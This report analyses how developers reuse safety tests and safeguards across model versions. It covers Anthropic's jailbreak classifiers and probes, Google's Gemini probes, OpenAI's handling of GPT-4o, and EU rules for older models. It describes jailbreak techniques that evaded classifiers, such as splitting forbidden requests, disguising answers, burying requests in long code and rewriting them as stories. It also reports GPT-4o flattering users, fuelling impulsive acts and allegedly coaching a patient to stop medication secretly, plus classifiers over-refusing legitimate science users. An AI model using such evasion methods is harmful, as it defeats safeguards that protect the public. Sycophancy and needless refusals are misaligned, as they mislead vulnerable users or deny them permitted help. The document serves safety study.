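Repeating every test for a small update can be wasteful. If Opus 4.1 was no better than Opus 4 on automated biology tests, a new trial with human participants would probably have produced similar results to the old one. The experts needed to run it could instead examine a model with new abilities. A full retest can also delay safety improvements, such as Opus 4.1's reduced cooperation with extreme misuse. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that frequent deadlines can also make each round of testing worse.

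Testing only some releases in full can save a lot. Suppose a full round of testing costs 10 and a partial round costs 2. Over six releases, full testing every time costs 60. Testing every third release in full and the rest partially costs 28, which saves 32, or 8 for each full round skipped. Partial testing is worthwhile if the harm from skipping a full round averages less than 8. That is plausible for a chatbot's tone. For help with biological weapons, even a small chance of missing a problem could outweigh the saving.

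The main objection to partial retesting, which follows from the CACE principle, is that developers can't reliably predict which tests a change will affect. A team that had retested only the Nerdy personality would have missed the mentions of goblins in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. Partial retesting is therefore safest when the screening tests closely track what the skipped tests measure. Biology exam scores plausibly track biological knowledge, for example, but exam scores are unlikely to track honesty.

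The other danger is drift. Suppose a developer accepts a new version if its refusal rate on dangerous requests is no more than half a percentage point below the last version's, which is about as much as sampling error can produce. Ten updates could then lower the rate from 99% to 94%, even though each one passed. Capability can drift upwards in the same way. If each update adds 60% to effective compute, no single update comes near a fourfold increase, but three of them multiply it by 4.1.

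Anthropic's former rule avoided this problem because it compared each model with the last one that had undergone comprehensive testing, so the third such update would have triggered a new round. The EU code has a similar effect when it requires a fully assessed reference. A developer can apply the same idea to refusals by keeping one old version as a fixed baseline and limiting the total decline from it. The developer must then keep the baseline model available and rerun it whenever the tests change. But if the baseline had hidden safety debt from the start, every later version will look acceptable by comparison.

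## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers across Claude generations

Developers can reuse a safeguard that sits outside the model when they release a new version, which can avoid some retraining and retesting. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor conversations with Claude and stop those that turn to making weapons. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic reduced their running cost from nearly a quarter of the cost of running Claude to about 1%. Much of the saving came from reading Claude's internal activations, so Anthropic now has to refit part of the safeguard for every new version.

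### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, here a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Its rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. The researchers add harmless queries and fine-tune a Claude model on the whole collection. Unlike OpenAI with its Safety Reasoner, Anthropic has to retrain its classifier when the rules change, but nobody has to collect the new examples by hand.

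The 2025 system used an input classifier, which read the prompt, and an output classifier, which read only the reply. The output classifier scored the reply again after every token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through without delaying harmless ones.

Anthropic tested a prototype of its jailbreak classifiers by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a forbidden subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten such questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

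To fix this, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

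Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the test, though in a real product it could have patched them as attacks came in.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first-generation classifiers. Some split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the prompt.

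These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so someone trying to build a weapon would get little help from the model under the first attack. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

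Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then monitors the reply in the context of the prompt. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when the researchers also gave it the reply. It cost 50% more to run than the pair because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### The cost of a cascade

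Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost as

c1 + f·c2

where c1 is the cost of screening all traffic, c2 is what the expensive classifier would cost if it read everything, and f is the share of traffic passed on to it.

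In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the main classifier's cost, c2, set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and screening accounts for 77% of it. Passing on less traffic would have saved little, because the total could not fall below 0.33.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from rebuilding the main classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 with more efficient software, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, but the formula gives 2.3, so the published figures don't fit together exactly. A safeguard built on a company's own small models can therefore need less compute when those models improve.

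The formula doesn't account for the attacks a cascade misses. If the screening classifier misses 2% of attacks, the system misses at least 2%, however good the main classifier is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to fool the weaker screening classifier. Anthropic therefore set its screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own collection. The resulting false alarms use extra compute but rarely affect users, because the system refuses a request only if the main classifier also flags it.

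### Probes on Claude's own activations

Since screening was now the largest cost, Anthropic replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned number and adds up the results. Claude computes the activations anyway, so c1 in the formula is practically zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

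Training the probe was harder than running it. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to classify a conversation while it is still in progress. Two conversations can begin with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one may turn harmful. If training treated every token of the harmful one as harmful, the probe would learn to flag the innocent opening.

Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

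The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, a factor of 7.9. This is in line with the eightfold reduction in the paper.

For the exchanges it passes on, the system adds the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, to the external classifier's score, weighted at 0.45. This ensemble caught more attacks than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Combining two external classifiers helped less because their outputs were more alike.

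The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which was more expensive than the first generation. The table shows the other comparisons, with the cost of the first generation set to 100:

| System | Relative cost | Final system is cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the 2026 tests | 100 | 29 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 43 |
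| Cascade with a small screening classifier | 27.8 | 8 |
| Final system, with a probe and an ensemble | 3.5 | – |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% overhead. This agrees fairly well with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute per token, because the external classifier uses the same amount per token whichever model it protects.

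### Red-teaming results and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
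| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the final system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust than the cascade. No one found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the final system were only as strong as the cascade, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. If it were as weak as the first generation, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between rounds.

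Participants in the bounty programme did not find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal figures also depend on the baseline. Anthropic ran the final system for a month in a shadow deployment, on real traffic but without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the company describes as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt first generation's 0.073%. The cascade without a probe had an even lower rate, 0.036%, so adding the probe saved a lot of compute but may have slightly increased refusals.

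### What a new Claude model can reuse

The classifiers divide fairly neatly into parts that Anthropic can reuse and parts that depend on a particular model:

| Component | Work needed for a new model |
|---|---|
| Written rules | None, unless the scope changes |
| Data generator and archive of past attacks | None, apart from adding new attacks |
| External classifier | Little, because it reads only text |
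| Probe | Refitting to the new model's activations |
| Thresholds and ensemble weights | Recalibration |
| Red teaming | A new round |

Keeping the detector separate also avoids changing Claude's training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that training the main model to detect jailbreaks could affect its other abilities and would make the detector harder to patch. Sharma and colleagues had tried fine-tuning models on successful attacks and found that what the models learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

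The best evidence for reusing the external classifier comes from comparing the first generation with the exchange classifier. In that test, the first generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models mattered little because the classifier determines most of a system's robustness. That is plausible for models of similar ability, but a stronger model may be able to decode a disguised request that the classifier can't.

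The probe doesn't carry over between models. Anthropic ran its probe experiments on Sonnet 4 and had to fit a new probe to Sonnet 4.5's activations to protect that model. Refitting takes fairly little work, though, because an existing classifier can supply the labels and using more than a quarter of the training data brought no improvement.

In the cost formula from the first section, the probe lowers the running cost (r·I) and raises the cost of refitting (R). Inference costs 40 per generation in that section's invented example, so a 23.7% overhead would cost 9.5 per generation and a 1% overhead would cost 0.4. Over three generations, the total would fall from 43.4 to 16.2 if the other costs stayed the same, or to 25.2 if the cheaper system doubled both the development and refitting costs.

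The saving is smaller relative to a cascade that works without a probe. Based on the relative costs above, that cascade would add about 6.6% to inference costs, and the final system about 0.8%. The probe would then save 2.3 per generation, so it is worth using if refitting and retesting it cost less than that. For an old model with a tenth of the traffic, it would save only 0.23. A developer adding protection to a model with few remaining users might do better with external classifiers alone.

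### Google's probes and changes in traffic

A probe can also need refitting when the model stays the same but people start using it differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked only at prompts. Their work has since informed the probes in Google's public Gemini products.

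Their simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones, where the researchers hid the harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code. If 100 suspicious tokens score 10 each and 900,000 others score 0, the average is about 0.001, so the harmful request barely affects the result.

Using the highest score instead of the average finds the request, but a long prompt also contains many more chances for a false alarm:

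| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest individual scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe learns which parts of the prompt to weigh most heavily. Training it on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The ten-token design did almost as well after training on about 3,200 mostly short examples. A developer that refits a probe for every version would save that difference each time, so a better design reduces both R and errors.

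Changes in traffic also affect the cost of a cascade. When a probe does the screening, nearly all of the cost comes from the exchanges it passes to the next stage. If users' habits changed and the share of exchanges passed on rose from 5.5% to 20%, Anthropic's cascade would cost about 3.6 times as much, even if every extra alarm were false.

In Google's slightly different cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases, both positive and negative, and a separately prompted Gemini model classifies only the uncertain ones. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than using Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything, at about 1/50 of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

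Both methods were much weaker against attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. The ten-token probe missed 42% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic's red-teaming results are better, but requests for help with hacking are unusually hard to classify because they look like legitimate security work.

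### Which Claude models have the classifiers

Anthropic first put the classifiers into regular service with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. It therefore applied stricter safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

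TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 came out at the same time without this stricter protection. Anthropic had found only modest improvements in its weapons-related abilities. The 2026 paper describes the final classifier system as protecting the next Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic could have extended the classifiers to older models, because it had already run them around Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the public demonstration and around Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a bounty programme before the launch of Opus 4. It kept Sonnet 3.7 under the older, lighter standard because it judged the model to be far enough below its danger threshold. It did not claim that a retrofit would be too expensive or difficult.

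That allocation is sensible for a safeguard that once added nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model. When the safeguard adds only 1%, cost is a much weaker reason to leave a model out. The harm to legitimate users may matter more, because even a low rate of false alarms mainly affects people who work in chemistry and biology. In the 2026 tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Because of this harm, Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions.

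### Gaps the classifiers leave

The classifiers cover very few subjects. For Opus 4, they initially blocked only information about biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to stop people from looking up single, widely available facts. They don't address fraud or misbehavior that the model itself initiates. Anthropic can extend them by writing new rules and generating new data, but each new subject requires separate tests and adds false alarms.

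The classifiers also leave the underlying model unchanged. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their first bounty programme, ordinary refusal training lowered their success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers, so it disappears if they fail.

During that programme, an ordinary coding error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The bug at first looked like a universal jailbreak. As with OpenAI's sandboxes, such an error exposes every model that runs behind the same software.

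Anthropic aims to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks. When a jailbreak fools a shared external classifier, one method is to have a model write many variations of the attack, then retrain the classifier to block them. Every model that uses the classifier benefits, whereas a weakness in the probes may need a separate repair for each model.

The classifiers don't help once the model's weights are public or stolen, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers. For that reason, Anthropic introduced stricter security for Opus 4's weights together with the classifiers. A developer that intends to publish its weights has to build the protection into the model itself, for example by filtering the pretraining data.

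## Adding safeguards to GPT-4o after release

Anthropic extended its classifiers mainly to new models, but OpenAI had to protect the users of an older one, GPT-4o, which it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Families later blamed the model for several deaths, while a small group of subscribers protested whenever OpenAI tried to remove it. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI reversed one update to GPT-4o, began sending some of its conversations to newer models, and then withdrew it from ChatGPT.

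### The April 2025 update

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training and combines many small changes that staff first test separately. One change in April added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.

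The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised it to paying users later that day.

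The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier weights and had already tested them. In the cost formula, both R (retraining) and E (retesting) were close to zero. But a rollback removes only the faults that the latest update introduced.

The tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The results of the general behaviour tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

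The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because both the test and the new reward depended on whether users liked the replies. A flattering model could do well on both. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### Four options for an old model

Some of the later allegations concern conversations after the rollback, so restoring the earlier version did not end the dispute over GPT-4o's safety. A developer in this position has roughly four options:

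| Option | What changes | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Its weights | Retraining and retesting | May remove the style its users want |
| Add rules around it | System prompt or classifiers | A small running cost | The tendency stays in the weights |
| Route sensitive messages to a newer model | The deployment stack | A detector and slower, dearer replies | Missed cases and unwanted switches |
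| Withdraw it | Access | Disruption for users and customers | Products may still depend on it |

In April, OpenAI had added a rule to GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap. For the longer term, it routed sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o and later withdrew the model. Its new training for these conversations went into GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model. Retraining GPT-4o would have required paying for a second round of work on a model with fewer and fewer users. Those users might still have been dissatisfied, because the warmth they valued is hard to separate from the excessive agreement that OpenAI wanted to remove.

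### How routing works

OpenAI announced the plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. For someone who has chosen GPT-4o, it works roughly like this:

1. The user sends a message.
2. A detector checks the conversation for signs of acute distress.
3. If it finds none, GPT-4o replies. Otherwise, GPT-5 or a reasoning model replies instead.
4. The system checks again at the next message, so GPT-4o can return.

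GPT-4o's weights don't need to change because GPT-5 can process GPT-4o's earlier replies as ordinary text. OpenAI had already covered part of the development cost when it built a router to choose between fast models and reasoning models. The protection can improve with no further work on GPT-4o, because any improvement to GPT-5 also applies to the conversations routed to it.

OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. They also take longer to reply, but OpenAI has published no figures for the added delay or computing. It estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment. Ignoring overlaps, that is roughly 900 sensitive messages per million.

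If the detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it switches 810 sensitive messages and 9,991 harmless ones to the reasoning model, so more than nine in ten switches are false alarms. If a reply from that model costs ten times as much, the total cost of replies rises by 9.7%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the increase to 1.6%. Most of the added expense and annoyance therefore comes from false alarms. The share of sensitive messages among GPT-4o's users may differ from the ChatGPT average used here.

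A detector can also miss a danger that builds up slowly over many messages. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise such risks, at first only for self-harm and harm to others. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

### The October 2025 figures

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which reports results for a GPT-5 update deployed on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers. Using real traffic, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65–80% compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5, but this estimate doesn't cover GPT-4o.

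OpenAI also used two other measures. Automated graders scored each version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject, and clinicians compared the new version's responses with those of GPT-4o:

| Subject | August GPT-5, acceptable responses | October GPT-5, acceptable responses | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
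| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant evidence for routing because they compare the old model with the one that might replace it. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71–77% of the time. But OpenAI gives only the relative reduction in bad responses, and a 39% reduction could mean going from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

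The August scores are low partly because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly. Even so, GPT-5 needed a large fix less than two months after its launch, so a developer can't assume that a newer model is safe to switch to without testing it. The update may also have slightly reduced factual accuracy, which fell from 46% to 44% on one set of questions.

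### Objections to silent switching

Users noticed the switches in September and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router that switched models one message at a time, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

That is weak notice, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. A label on each rerouted reply would cost almost nothing. Learning that software had flagged their message might upset someone in distress, but wording the label carefully seems better than omitting it.

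Letting people opt out is harder to defend. A person who believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may be the least willing to accept a more sceptical model. But if most switches are false alarms, OpenAI is mostly overriding the choices of people who don't need protection. In January 2026, Nairametrics (2026) quoted a paying customer who said that GPT-4o chats about Airbnb kept getting flagged, while chats with o3 and GPT-4.1 did not. One person's account doesn't establish how often the router made mistakes.

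### The withdrawal from ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, it restored the model for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

The company's stated reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It did not mention safety. It said it had restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time and preferred the model's warmth. It also said their feedback had since shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

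Fortune (2026) calculates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people a day. Some of them objected that GPT-5.2 was no substitute, partly because its added guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would be frustrating and promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "preachy" replies in its newer models.

A small share of users can account for a larger share of the harm. By 2026, people had to subscribe and deliberately select GPT-4o to use it, so its remaining users probably included many of the people most attached to it. They had the most to lose from its withdrawal and perhaps the greatest need for protection.

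Removing the model from ChatGPT did not remove it everywhere:

| Where people used GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the chat version for developers | 16 or 17 February 2026 |
| Custom assistants in business and education accounts | 3 April 2026 |
| Two 2024 versions for developers | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI offers the two 2024 versions through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their own products. ChatGPT's router isn't part of those products, so a company that builds a companion app on GPT-4o has to provide its own safeguards. Judging by their dates, both versions predate the April 2025 update, so they don't contain its fault.

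OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, according to its list of model retirements. That is three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is about a shutdown "without required notice". Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on the same date, though OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for continued access.

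### The lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed the first group of lawsuits over GPT-4o in California courts in November 2025. In one, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Other complaints include the allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google announcement.

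In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Classifying it as a service would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

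In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge let the case continue alongside a state lawsuit brought for the mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

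State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. The eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their complaints also cover children's data and autonomous agents, which means much of the litigation goes beyond GPT-4o.

The lawsuit most relevant to the withdrawal concerns Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who died on about 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents sued on 27 October. They allege that in January GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication and at times encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* quotes OpenAI calling the case "an incredibly heartbreaking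 situation". The company said the model was an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that newer models better recognised when someone might need urgent attention. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Her parents also argue that OpenAI could have added a stricter rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they point to the company's published rules for its models, in which copyright is a firm limit that users can't override but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. A firm limit on advice about prescriptions would not have required a new base model. However, it could also have blocked harmless questions about medicines, and the model might not have followed it.

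### When a safer successor is enough

Leaving an old model unrepaired is reasonable if its users will soon move to a successor that handles the same situations better. Going by the clinicians' ratings, GPT-5 did so after its October 2025 update. The engineers who would have retrained GPT-4o could instead improve a model that far more people used, and GPT-4o's users could still get some of the benefit through the router.

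This reasoning depends on how long the old model will remain in service. Suppose a repair costs 3, as in the first section's invented example (1 for retraining and 2 for retesting), takes two months, and then halves the harm. If the model will be withdrawn in six months, the repair reduces harm for only four, so it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds 1.5 per month. If the model stays for 17 months, the threshold falls to 0.4. After the launch of GPT-5, GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for about six months, and its API versions will have lasted 17. When OpenAI restored the model in August 2025, it hadn't set a date for the final withdrawal, so it could not have known which figure to use.

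A successor also protects only the people who use it. If the allegations in the Wan case are correct, GPT-4o gave dangerous advice months after safer models and the router had become available. OpenAI had described the router as responding to signs of acute distress, and a question about reducing a prescription may not show any. The newer models' greater safety would then be a poor defence of GPT-4o's advice, though it would be a good reason to have moved users sooner.

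Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the need to fix its successor either. One of the 33 coordinated cases concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT responded dangerously after he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, more than a month after GPT-4o was removed from the service.

The argument is weakest for products built on the API. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum whether a related model would disappear there too, because he needed to switch before his live product went down. Developers like him must retest their software on a new model, so a withdrawal moves part of E from OpenAI to its customers. Retraining GPT-4o would have created some of the same work, because any change to the weights can alter a product's behaviour. OpenAI could have reduced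 the risk without changing the weights by offering API customers the distress detector and letting them decide how their products should respond to its alarms.

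## Models already on the market under the EU AI Act

OpenAI decided for itself how long to keep GPT-4o and which safeguards to add. The AI Act now limits that freedom in the European Union. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, when companies were already selling many AI products, and most of its duties began later. Lawmakers therefore had to decide which requirements to set for products designed before those duties applied.

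The answer depends on the kind of product. The Act treats a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, separately from an AI system, the finished product that people use. Some systems count as high-risk, for example because employers use them to choose staff or because they are safety components of regulated products. After changes that the EU made in July 2026, these are the main rules for older products:

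| Product | Released in the EU before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system in a listed field, such as employment | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant change in design |

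A provider, usually the developer, that releases a product on or after the date in the second column has to comply from the start.

### The 2027 deadline for general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

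For a model released since 2 August 2025, the provider must meet all of these obligations immediately. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) notes, for example, that the training summary is due on the day of release, while providers of older models have until August 2027. However, the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, and it invited companies with models already in training to explain how and when they would comply.

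A model can be withdrawn before the two years are up. OpenAI plans to end developers' general access to GPT-4o more than six months before the deadline. Unless OpenAI still offers something built on the same base at the deadline, it may never have to make GPT-4o comply with these duties.

### When providers need not retrain or unlearn

A provider that keeps an older model on the market may find that it trained on material it should have left out. The European Commission does not require providers of models released before 2 August 2025 to retrain them, or to make them unlearn the material, in any of three situations:

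1. It is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past.
2. Some of the information about the training data is not available.
3. Retrieving that information would cause the provider a disproportionate burden.

Suppose a company collected web pages in 2023 and kept no record of which sites had objected to the use of their text for training. It can't now tell which pages to remove. It may leave the model as it is, but must clearly disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content.

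The third condition covers only the burden of retrieving information, so a company with complete records can't rely on it merely because a new pretraining run would cost millions. The company might instead argue under the first condition that retraining is impossible in practice. The guidelines don't explain how strict that test is, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, paraphrases it as whether retraining is "feasible".

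This relief most likely covers only copyright and data duties. Two of the three conditions concern missing information on training data, and the provider must make its disclosures in the two documents on copyright and data. The paragraph doesn't mention systemic risk, and a lost record of web pages has no bearing on whether a model helps people build weapons. A company could still argue for a broader reading because the paragraph's opening words refer to retraining and unlearning in general. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

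Even without the relief, the safety duties rarely require a company to retrain a model. They require effective measures proportionate to the risk, so a provider whose old model can provide dangerous virology information could add a safeguard classifier. If no safeguard outside the model were adequate, the provider could not cite a gap in its data records as a reason to leave the model unchanged. From August 2027, the Commission could then ask the provider to reduce the risk or recall the model.

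### One pretraining run, one model

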